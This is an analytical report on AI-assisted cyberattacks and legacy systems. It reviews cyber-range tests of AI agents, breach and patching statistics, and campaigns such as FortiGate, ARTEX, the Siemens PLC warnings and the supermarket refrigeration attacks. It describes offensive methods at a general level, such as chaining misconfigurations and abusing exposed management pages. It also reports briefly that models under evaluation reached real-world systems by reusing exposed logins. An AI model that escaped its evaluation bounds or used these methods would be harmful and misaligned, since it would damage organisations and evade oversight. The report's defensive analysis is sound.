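All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator-level access, even on this fairly well-run network. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but only two were found by most of the professionals, and most of the others were found by one or two people. A network that passes a single test may therefore still have many vulnerabilities.

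The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some activity that they would normally have blocked. This helped both the people and the agents, so it casts more doubt on how easily they got in than on how they ranked. The study was also shorter than most commercial tests, which usually last one or two weeks, and it included only ten professionals, too few to reliably estimate how agents compare with the profession as a whole.

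### Old equipment and industrial systems

Outdated encryption on the university network kept the human professionals out of one old machine but did not stop ARTEMIS. Many servers have a built-in controller that lets administrators manage them remotely. Six of the ten professionals found a vulnerability in a controller with a modern web interface. An older controller had the same vulnerability, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and none of the professionals got any further. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which used text commands instead of a browser, broke into the older controller.

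The old controller had been safe from the professionals only because it was awkward to use, and this awkwardness did not slow the agents. A single case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that age alone is a poor defence.

Working through text was a handicap for ARTEMIS on another device, which shows a Windows machine's screen remotely. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of the machine through this device. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface and reported less serious faults in the device. When the team later pointed it towards this vulnerability and three others it had missed, it found each of them in at least one trial. Lin and colleagues concluded that it had more trouble recognising promising weaknesses than exploiting them. They expect agents that can operate graphical screens to overcome much of the problem. This matters to operators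 of older industrial plant, many of whom run it from graphical control screens.

In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. In May the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and Shah quotes AISI as saying that no model had done so before. The April failure suggests that an intruder targeting a plant's industrial equipment can still find its ordinary IT harder to get past.

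Real plants could be harder to attack than a range. They may combine machinery from several decades, and a mistake could trip a safety system or alert an operator. But an intruder who only wants to stop production may not need to understand the machinery well. Cooling Tower therefore provides evidence that agents can work through a simulated industrial network, but little evidence about how reliably they could cause a particular kind of physical damage.

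The FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". Both did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what models find difficult.

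Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy may hide partial progress, because a range with a single final goal records the same result for a model that nearly reaches it as for one that achieves nothing. Sol could already find some unknown flaws in real products, so owners should not treat models of its class as harmless.

### From hardened ranges to weak networks

Test results show what an agent can do under stated conditions, and roughly what it costs. Repeating a test with newer models also shows how capabilities are changing, as long as the test stays hard enough to separate the models. Failures are less informative than successes, because a better framework or larger budget might have changed the result.

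Tests on ranges cannot show how often intruders will use these abilities. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, which may explain some of the delay, and criminals also need time to adopt new tools.

AISI's published results also do not show how well agents would do against defenders who respond. In April it said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Such defences could make attacks much less profitable. If a monitoring team stopped nine out of ten attacks on a network like Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise always succeed at a cost of $168 per attempt, an attacker would need to gain $1,680 from each successful attack to break even, rather than $168.

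An agent that can take over Zero Energy should usually be able to take over a weaker network too. Removing protections leaves the existing routes open and adds easier ones. This may not always hold, because weak networks are often messy and an agent can get lost in them. In the trials with hints, ARTEMIS often reported minor faults on a machine and moved on without finding the serious one. An old network might also contain equipment the model has little information about. These problems seem more likely to slow an agent than to stop it, especially when another attempt costs so little.

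Some unplanned evidence supports this. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. According to Martin, most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details. The account doesn't count failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. It does show that agents capable of sophisticated work will use a simple opening when they find one, and most openings in weak networks are simple.

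Hardening a network can still help. The protections in Zero Energy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, even with the model's safeguards off and nobody responding to its attacks. Whether they would stop a real intruder depends partly on which models the intruder can get.

AISI's tests suggest that criminals who rely on open-weight models will have to wait several months for the abilities of closed ones. In August 2026 it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap applies to whole ranges, an open-weight model able to finish The Last Ones should have appeared between August and November 2026. One able to take over Zero Energy would follow between March and June 2027, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's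 release in mid-November. These dates are rough because the gap may change or differ between tasks.

On that timetable, intruders with open-weight models can probably already take over a network like the wholesaler's once they are inside. A well-protected company may have a few more months before the same intruders can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did. Even then, its protections should delay them by hours, but the delay will help only if somebody is watching the network.

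## What internet scans and incident statistics show

Tests on cyber ranges measure what AI agents can do. To learn how intruders get into real organisations, researchers use internet-wide scans, decoy systems, catalogues of exploited flaws and collections of breach reports. All of these predate AI-assisted intrusion, and each has gaps that matter to owners of legacy systems.

### How researchers count weaknesses and break-ins

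An internet-wide scan sends a short request to a vast number of addresses and records which ones answer and what software they seem to run. It could find the wholesaler's firewall, its camera and the login page that the installer left open. It would miss the cold-store PC, which is behind the firewall. It might also not show whether the firewall has last spring's update, because many devices do not report their exact software version.

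A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so almost everyone who connects to it is scanning or attacking. Honeypots record well which passwords and flaws attackers try, and how soon they try a flaw after it is published. They are less useful for measuring targeted attacks, since an intruder who researches victims has little reason to pick a decoy.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists individual flaws to help owners decide what to patch first. CISA adds a flaw when it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, such as a patch. The catalogue does not record how many times attackers have used each flaw. The camera's factory password would not normally have a CVE number, so attacks like Mirai's could go on for years without CISA adding an entry.

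Breach datasets start from victims, so they come closer to measuring harm. But they include only break-ins that somebody noticed and then reported or paid someone to investigate. A twenty-person wholesaler that wipes an infected PC and carries on probably won't appear in any of them.

### How intruders first get in

The best-known breach dataset is the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the US telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws only on Mandiant's own cases, which amount to more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The two reports give nearly the same figure for exploited flaws, despite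 their different methods.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or misused login | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving staff | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting | 11% voice phishing, 6% email phishing |
| Foothold left by another group | – | 10% |

Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone, so it overlaps with what Mandiant calls voice phishing.

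In the previous DBIR, misused logins led with 22% and exploited flaws accounted for 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reported that Verizon's researchers mostly attribute the change to owners' growing inability to keep up with patches. The dates also count against AI as the main cause. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents up to 31 October 2025, and Mandiant's figures stop two months later. The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began in September 2026, so neither dataset can confirm or contradict it. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

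The fall in the share of intrusions that begin with stolen logins does not mean the password problem is solved either. One route's share can shrink because another route has grown. In the 10% of Mandiant's cases that began with another group's foothold, the figures don't show how that group got in, and it may have used a stolen password.

The table has no row for weak default settings. Mandiant counts a break-in as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, and it files a case under stolen credentials when the earliest sign of a break-in is a login with a valid password. An intruder who used the factory password on the wholesaler's camera might therefore be counted under stolen credentials, even though the password wasn't stolen. The 32% covers break-ins through unpatched or unpatchable software, and the share that start with a bad setting is unknown.

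Mandiant's percentages also leave out cases in which investigators could not work out how the intruder got in. Edge devices probably account for a disproportionate share of these cases, because they store few logs and cannot run ordinary security software. Kutscher describes a backdoor that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of the first break-in had gone by the time anyone looked.

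Regional figures require more caution. Exploits accounted for 64% of Mandiant's cases in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region in 2024 and 33% in 2025, but small numbers probably explain part of that change. Verizon's figures by industry range from 20% in healthcare to 38% in manufacturing. Both sectors have a lot of old equipment, but Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons.

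Neither company's headline figures separate unsupported devices from supported ones, so they cannot show how many break-ins began with an end-of-support firewall. A scan could estimate how many unsupported devices are exposed to the internet, but only if it could identify each device's model and someone checked that model against the maker's support dates. POST's figure for risky legacy systems in the UK public sector doesn't measure this exposure, because it covers the systems organisations own, whether or not outsiders can reach them.

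### How long owners take to patch

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon's patching figures draw on more than a billion anonymised records from Qualys, which sells software for finding unpatched systems. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The 43-day median presumably covers only completed fixes. If it included the other 74% of flaws, there would be no median to report, because fewer than half had been fully fixed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* mistakenly calls the figure a mean. A few systems left unpatched for years would push a mean much higher.

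The median organisation had 50% more KEV flaws to patch than the year before. A team that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 38 of 150 the next would see its rate fall from 38% to 25%, very close to the drop Verizon found. This rough arithmetic fits the view that owners are working about as hard as before but falling behind.

The 43 days covers KEV flaws of every kind. The most recent figures for edge devices alone come from the 2025 DBIR, which ASIS International quoted. Edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited flaws, up from 3% a year earlier. Owners fully fixed about 54% of edge-device flaws during the year, taking a median of 32 days, whereas they fixed 38% of KEV flaws in general. This seems to conflict with Mandiant's finding that organisations often leave edge devices out of their patching programmes. Both could be true if Qualys's records mostly describe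 devices that organisations were already checking.

Bad settings can last far longer than software flaws. Verizon also found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in their cloud accounts. Changing a password needs no patch and little or no downtime, so technical difficulty cannot explain the delay, and perhaps nobody had listed those settings.

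### Time to exploit

Mandiant reports that the mean time to exploit, measured from the patch's release rather than the flaw's disclosure, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers were exploiting flaws before the patches came out.

Prompt patching can protect against most exploited flaws even when the mean time from patch to exploitation is −7 days, as Mandiant estimates. Suppose makers patch 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit five of them, one starting 60 days before its patch and the others 2, 5, 8 and 10 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 5 days after the patch. An owner who installed every patch within a day would have closed four of the five flaws in time. The other 995 flaws do not affect the mean, which covers only exploited flaws.

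The figure can also improve while things get worse. Suppose attackers in the same example begin using five more flaws, each with a patch released 300 days earlier. They now exploit twice as many flaws, but the mean rises from −7 days to 146.5, as though they had become slower. This could happen if AI makes old flaws in obscure products worth attacking, in which case a rising mean might be bad news for the wholesaler.

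In Mandiant's own cases, attackers continued to exploit flaws after patches came out. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP patched it in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before its July patches, and three more used it after. Prompt patching would have kept out only the later groups, which were the majority in both cases.

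Defenders may have only a day or two to fix a flaw. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from a British security company, describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration, and another that they exploited within 36 hours. In June 2026 CISA cut the deadline for fixing the highest-risk flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. The median of 43 days is far longer than that.

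Mandiant's time to exploit is undefined for the cold-store PC because there is no patch to count from. The statistic also covers only the first known attack on a flaw. On a machine that stays unpatched for years, most of the danger comes later, after reusable attacks have spread.

### The surge in discovered flaws

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched its annual report in November 2026 by pointing to the Linux kernel project, which had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs many routers, cameras and firewalls as well as servers. Its developers used to deal with around 500 vulnerabilities per release. That rose to roughly 1,200 with version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 with version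 7.2, an increase that Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* attributes to people using AI to find bugs.

Most of these flaws would be little use to an intruder. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the technology site Phoronix as saying they are mostly low-priority and often in old or obscure drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. *Re* (Alsawaf, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives a more detailed breakdown of the 481 kernel flaws published in roughly the first three weeks of July. Alsawaf, who works on the kernel for CIQ, a company that distributes Linux, sorted the flaws using Anthropic's Claude models.

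A cheap model read the descriptions and set aside 214 flaws as clearly not urgent. Claude Sonnet then read the code of each remaining fix and dropped another 204. The more expensive Claude Opus analysed the last 63 in depth, kept 27, and then tried to refute its own findings on those. Nine still counted as serious, but only for particular setups, such as computers used for network storage. None was an emergency for Linux users in general. The analysis cost about $192, or 40 cents a flaw.

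These verdicts come from models checking other models, so some are probably wrong. The later stages did catch errors, including where an earlier stage had wrongly rated two flaws as ways for a local user to gain more control. Alsawaf concludes that a single pass by a model is unreliable.

The results also apply to systems that still get updates. Alsawaf dismisses several flaws because the developers have already fixed them, including one that might have let an intruder gain further control of a machine. Those flaws still matter on an affected device that will never receive the fixes. Alsawaf dismisses many others, however, because they affect only very recent kernels, which old devices do not run. One of the nine serious flaws, in the code for network storage, has been there since version 3.1, released in 2011. An unsupported storage box that uses that code may have had the flaw since it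 left the factory, and the flaw's description is now public.

Another reason more discoveries need not lead to more attacks is that the flaws already existed. When a friendly researcher finds one and the owner installs the fix, attackers have one fewer to find. Attackers also need only one flaw that works on a given target, so 2,000 flaws may be little more useful to them than 500. The surge helps attackers when fixes come out faster than owners can install them, because they can use each fix to locate the flaw. The surge also takes up defenders' time. The Linux team once published 432 CVE entries in two days (Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days*), and every administrator had to work out which of them mattered.

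According to Martin, experts had not seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries when Horne spoke. The NCSC later reported more AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if, as the agency says, intruders have mainly been using AI on familiar weaknesses.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

Scans have also found attackers' own systems. Many operators of ARTEX, the AI framework that its developer withdrew in October, have left its control consoles open to the internet. A count of crawl data found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, so withdrawing the tool did not stop it from spreading.

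The total does not measure the number of attackers, because security researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX, some people must have installed it out of curiosity after reading about it, and one person can run several copies. The count is also cumulative, so a copy that ran for one afternoon in October counts as much as one that is still running, and a copy that moves to a new address may be counted twice. Address changes inflated the raw count of Mirai-infected devices in the same way.

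Scans can also undercount, because they miss consoles kept on private networks, and criminals have more reason to hide theirs than curious students do. The number of consoles also doesn't indicate the number of attacks, since a few very active groups could do more damage than thousands of idle installations. The security company CrowdStrike linked one group to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations.

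The count is still evidence of access to the tool. Thousands of people or organisations had probably got it running by late November, so obtaining it was no longer much of an obstacle.

### Recognising AI in the evidence

After a break-in, investigators usually have records of connections, logins and commands. Any AI model the intruder used ran elsewhere, on the intruder's computer or a cloud service, so these records don't include its reasoning. A password attempt looks the same whether a person, a script or a model generated it. Sophos concludes that AI use is often invisible in such records, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove.

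In one case, in May 2026, Sophos proved that an intruder had used AI because the intruder had left a device running inside a customer's network. Investigators found about a dozen AI agents on the device, along with the agents' notes. The agents were writing malware and testing it against security products. The investigators found no sign of AI inside the finished malware. The same operator later carried out ransomware attacks, and a victim who examined only the malware would probably have had no reason to suspect that AI had helped write it.

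Investigators can look for indirect signs of AI use, such as the fast decisions and quickly reworked requests that the FBI describes. Speed alone is weak evidence, because attacks can get faster for other reasons. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group had started installing the second group's tools during the break-in.

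Mandiant's report includes a table of how often its investigators recorded each attack technique in the security industry's main catalogue. Obtaining AI tools appears at 0.2%. That is the lowest figure above zero in the table, and the other small figures rise in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, so it probably represents a single investigation out of roughly 400. It doesn't mean that the other 99.8% of intruders did without AI. Verizon reports that the median attacker sought AI's help with 15 documented techniques, but that figure seems to describe attackers already caught using AI, and it doesn't measure their share of all breaches.

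Low visibility distorts trends as well as totals. Suppose intruders use AI in 300 of 1,000 break-ins and investigators can prove it in 5% of those 300, so they report 15 cases. If investigators learn what to look for and can prove 20% the next year, they will report 60 cases even if nothing else changes, and AI-assisted attacks will seem to have quadrupled. Better detection could explain some of the rise that the NCSC has reported since September, because warnings about ARTEX gave defenders specific signs to search for, including the tool's name in account names and web requests. The published figures are not enough to determine how much, and the FBI, which has warned of attacks on governments worldwide, has not given a count of incidents.

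## Reported attacks in which intruders used AI

Accounts of individual attacks give details that break-in statistics lack, such as which weakness the intruder used to get in and where the intruder gave up. They are evidence about AI only if someone has established that the intruder used it, and nobody has done so for one of the most damaging attacks of 2026.

### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, one intruder got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate devices are firewalls, and many also serve as VPN gateways. Amazon's threat researchers described the campaign in the AWS post *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). They think the intruder was a Russian-speaking individual or small group seeking money, with low to medium technical skill.

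Owners had left the management pages of their FortiGate devices, where administrators change the firewall's settings, open to the internet and protected only by a username and password. The intruder scanned for these pages and tried commonly reused logins, getting into about 15 devices a day. The researchers saw no sign that the intruder used a flaw in FortiGate's software. In 2016, Mirai broke into devices in much the same way, but far faster, with a fixed list of passwords. AI apparently wrote some of the intruder's scanning scripts, but this part of the campaign did not depend on it.

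AI helped the intruder more after they got past the firewall. A FortiGate's configuration file contains recoverable passwords and the layout of the network behind it, and every network is different. The intruder used AI-assisted scripts to sort the stolen files and an AI-written tool to survey each network from inside. They also used models from at least two commercial providers to write attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Once, the intruder gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked for a plan to get into the remaining systems.

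At several organisations, the intruder took over the central directory of user accounts and copied all its login details. In at least one case, the chief administrator's password was either weak or the same as one in the firewall's configuration. The intruder also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do. AWS reports no ransom demands, so the confirmed harm is stolen logins and network details, which could let this intruder or another return.

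The intruder mostly failed when there was no easy way in. Their notes record services that owners had patched, connections they had closed, and flaws that did not apply to the version in use. Some of the flaws the intruder tried dated from 2019. The intruder described one victim's key systems as "well-protected" and looked for easier targets, as they usually did in such cases. According to AWS, the models gave technically accurate commands, but the intruder could not adapt a plan when conditions differed or fix attack code that did not work.

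This should reassure owners less now than it did in February. The weak point seems to have been the person, who had to interpret each failure. An agentic framework returns failures to the model automatically, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was building and repairing its own tools on AISI's hardened range. A more capable system might not have moved on so readily.

Amazon could establish the use of AI because the intruder had stored attack plans, victims' files and the source code of their tools unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The code also had features typical of unpolished AI output, such as comments that only repeated function names. Few other cases have evidence this direct.

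The report does not give the number of login pages the intruder tried, so owners cannot use the figure of 600 to estimate how likely an intruder is to get in through an exposed page. If the intruder tried 6,000 pages, one in ten had a password weak enough to guess, but if the intruder tried 600,000, only one in a thousand did.

Zafar (2026), in *AI turns simple FortiGate gap into breaches*, argues that we can learn more from the campaign about exposed management pages than about AI. Zafar works for Hadrian, a company that sells automated attack testing. He is clearly right about how the intruder got in. His argument is less convincing about what followed, because a person of modest skill would have struggled to write so many tools or study so many unfamiliar networks without AI. AWS says that a collection of tools this large would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

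### ARTEX

A person ran the FortiGate campaign with help from AI, whereas the ARTEX framework automates much more of the work. The FBI dates ARTEX's release to July 2026 and its first known misuse to August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) also dates the release to August, which would shorten that gap. Both criminals and state-backed groups have used ARTEX against targets that include banks, hospitals, manufacturers and governments.

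These are some of the campaigns that the FBI's notice of 13 November and Greig describe:

| Target | Reported by | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms | FBI, CrowdStrike | Theft of personal data on about 67,000 people |
| ConnectWise, an IT management software company | FBI, Microsoft | Access, or attempted sign-ins, to over 2,250 customer accounts |
| Users of commercial AI services | Amazon | Theft of access keys, which paid for further attacks |
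| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Amazon | Attempts to get past identity checks with live deepfakes |

The second row is vague because two versions of the FBI's notice differ. In the version dated 13 November, the FBI wrote that the attack on ConnectWise's backup service "enabled access" to the accounts. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, has "attempted sign-ins" instead. Attempts may fail, so if the later wording is a correction, the number of customers whose accounts the intruders entered is unknown and could be much smaller.

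The FBI says ARTEX excels at finding and exploiting supplier portals, staff applications, legacy services and other systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. An agent can check all of these systems, which a skilled person with limited time might skip.

The FBI added in its 5 December notice that AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. Suppose the wholesaler has a public server holding an old handover note with a password in it, a VPN that accepts that password, and an ordinary account with more rights than it needs. An owner who ranks faults one at a time might rate each as low priority and never get to them, even though an intruder could use them together to reach the whole network.

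The fastest ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. That is quicker than GPT-6.2 Astra's best run on Zero Energy, but AISI built that range to be hard. The FBI gives no comparable time for attacks on the same victims without ARTEX, so the figure doesn't show how much faster the tool makes an attack.

ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which sets off alarms, but the FBI warns that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond before the intruders reach their goal. An attack on the wholesaler that began at 11 p.m. could be over by 2 a.m., six hours before anyone arrived to read the alerts.

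Greig reports that, in the operation Amazon studied, intruders used stolen AI access keys to run the models that searched for more keys. Because the owners of the stolen accounts were paying for the AI, part of the cost c in the break-even formula fell on them instead of the attacker. This lowers the break-even gain even if the price of AI does not fall.

Most of these intruders did not need the strongest models either. Inexpensive Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers analysed.

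People still choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a report in The Hacker News. The FBI calls the attacks "largely automated", which is compatible with this because the automation covers the work between choosing a victim and taking the data. Choosing targets takes little time, since one person could list 200 organisations in an afternoon. CrowdStrike says a group it calls Vapor Panda went after about that many with ARTEX in October.

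Investigators have good evidence that attacks that used ARTEX involved AI, because the framework cannot work without a model and sometimes leaves its name behind. But an intruder can remove the name, and other frameworks may not leave one.

The December notice extended the warning from ARTEX to AI-enabled attacks in general and added law enforcement to the known targets. The FBI did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Switzerland's cyber agency has confirmed five attacks that involved AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup. This small count includes only the cases that one country's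 agency could confirm.

The FBI published its November notice during a run of major outages in the United States. Microsoft 365 failed on the Thursday, aviation authorities halted flights nationwide on the Friday, and several banks had trouble the following Monday. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX caused any of these problems, and Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults. Also on the Monday, hackers exploited a flaw in a website-optimisation service to insert malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations. Officials had not linked that attack to AI either.

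### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026. It confirmed the attack four weeks later, after the news organisation POLITICO had reported it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name a tool (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cyber-security service for EU institutions, had identified a link to ARTEX.

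The victim's confirmation is good evidence that AI was involved, but the evidence for ARTEX's role is a press report of what investigators found. The Commission has not said who was responsible, which weakness they used or how quickly they moved. Without those details, the attack provides no evidence about legacy systems or weak defaults in particular.

The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission taking several applications offline as a precaution. It had restored most of them by the time it confirmed the attack, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff in general, but the Commission notified "affected individuals",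 so the attack may have exposed some people's data. Investigators knew of no ransom demand.

Regnier defended the delay by saying that publicity about defensive measures could make them less effective. Other victims have the same reason to stay silent, and most are less likely than the Commission to attract reporters.

The Commission had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, one in January and one in March. Officials have not linked the three. Both earlier breaches came before ARTEX's release, so intruders could get in without it.

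### Siemens industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that operates machinery such as pumps and valves. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of an "active threat" to Siemens S7 PLCs. *Siemens PLC a Threat Target* (gHale, 2026) lists energy, water, chemicals, manufacturing, and food and agriculture among the sectors most at risk.

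The intruders used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and tried to exploit known vulnerabilities in them. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that their scripts were AI-generated and disguised as ordinary monitoring software. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) adds that the intruders used the scripts both to get into controllers and to do further work once inside. The agencies said that AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to produce such tools and had helped the intruders adapt to defences.

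AI was reportedly used here mainly to write code. A script written by a model may not need a model to run, just as Mirai didn't. The script would be equally dangerous to the owner of an exposed controller if a skilled person had written it, but fewer people could have written it without AI.

It is unclear whether the AI-generated scripts ever damaged anything. The agencies described the activity as probable reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (Jones, 2026) describes attempts to exploit the devices. Greig reports no figures for victims or successful break-ins, and the agencies did not name the intruders.

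About two weeks before the Siemens warning, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions that also targeted PLCs and allegedly involved Iranian hackers. The warning does not establish that those intrusions used AI. The agencies treated the Siemens activity as one part of a wider threat and did not attribute it to Iran.

If the agencies relied on the style of the code to judge that the scripts were AI-generated, their evidence is weaker than Amazon's. A hurried programmer can also write pointless comments, and an intruder can tidy up a model's work. The plans and victim data on the FortiGate intruder's server are much harder to explain without AI use.

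Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that such attackers used to lack expertise but now lack only time. He also cited the advisory's statement that most users of these controllers do not know they are exposed, because an outside supplier set up the connection. The wholesaler could be in the same position if its refrigeration engineer arranged remote access to the cold-store PC without telling anyone.

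### The supermarket refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in fridges and freezers at supermarkets across France, in some cases to about 50°C, ruining the food. Kovacs (2026), in *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*, reported that about 700 stores were hit. The head of Intermarché, one of the affected chains, gave an early estimate of tens of millions of euros in losses in a single day, according to Novaknown's *Hackers Cooked French Supermarket Fridges Through Controllers Danfoss Stopped Patching Years Ago* (2026).

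A second wave came three weeks later, in the early hours of 2 November. It hit more than 50 stores in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a few in Sweden, according to *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026). Nobody has claimed responsibility for either wave, and investigators do not know whether the same people carried out both.

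Much more is known about the weakness than about the attackers. According to the French cyber-security agency, ANSSI, the attackers in France exploited flaws in the management pages of refrigeration controllers that owners had exposed to the internet (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the second wave used the same flaw and that many of the units were past their end of support and had no patch. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, said that most of its affected units were of two models, which it had stopped updating in 2016 and 2021.

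Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. A spokesperson for Belgium's national cyber-security centre told Martin that the agency did not yet know, but that it was concerned about a growing number of incidents, partly because of AI. Euronews' *Hacked fridges show the cost of 'vintage' infrastructure* (2026) also presents the view of an executive at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, that AI adds to the danger from ageing systems. That may be true in general, but neither statement is evidence about who or what attacked the supermarkets.

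The attackers would have had little need for AI. Hundreds of stores used controllers from a few manufacturers, and anyone on the internet could reach the flaws in them, so a fixed script could have repeated the same attack at each store. Mirai was a scalable attack of this kind. AI might have helped someone find the flaws or write the script, but it would have added little once the script worked. Attackers had hit similar equipment before. Martin cites an October 2025 Danfoss newsletter that describes attacks on the company's controllers in Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and in 40 stores in Israel.

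The refrigeration attacks are still important evidence about legacy systems because they did more visible physical damage than any of the confirmed AI cases, and they hit ordinary shops through old equipment that owners had left online. Accounts from two companies suggest that the way a shop was connected may have affected whether it escaped. The Swedish chain Ica said that the affected stores had connections outside its central network. Sabcobel, a Belgian installer, knew of about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages, and said that most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. It did not say whether those 20 units belonged to the customers who hadn't moved, so the comparison is only suggestive.

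### The NCSC's summary of 24 November

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic frameworks, of which ARTEX was getting the most attention. The intruders' software tried an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold for further work (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

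The agency found no new weaknesses in these attacks, and Martin quotes it as saying that the frameworks' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". This is compatible with the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, because a model can supply much of the skill needed to use these old, widely available tools.

The published accounts give no figures for the "marked rise", which could mean an increase from two incidents to ten or from 200 to 1,000. By late September, Martin had reported no rise in attacks to match the surge in patches, so the change seems to have become visible within about two months. That timing matches ARTEX's spread, though better detection may account for part of the rise.

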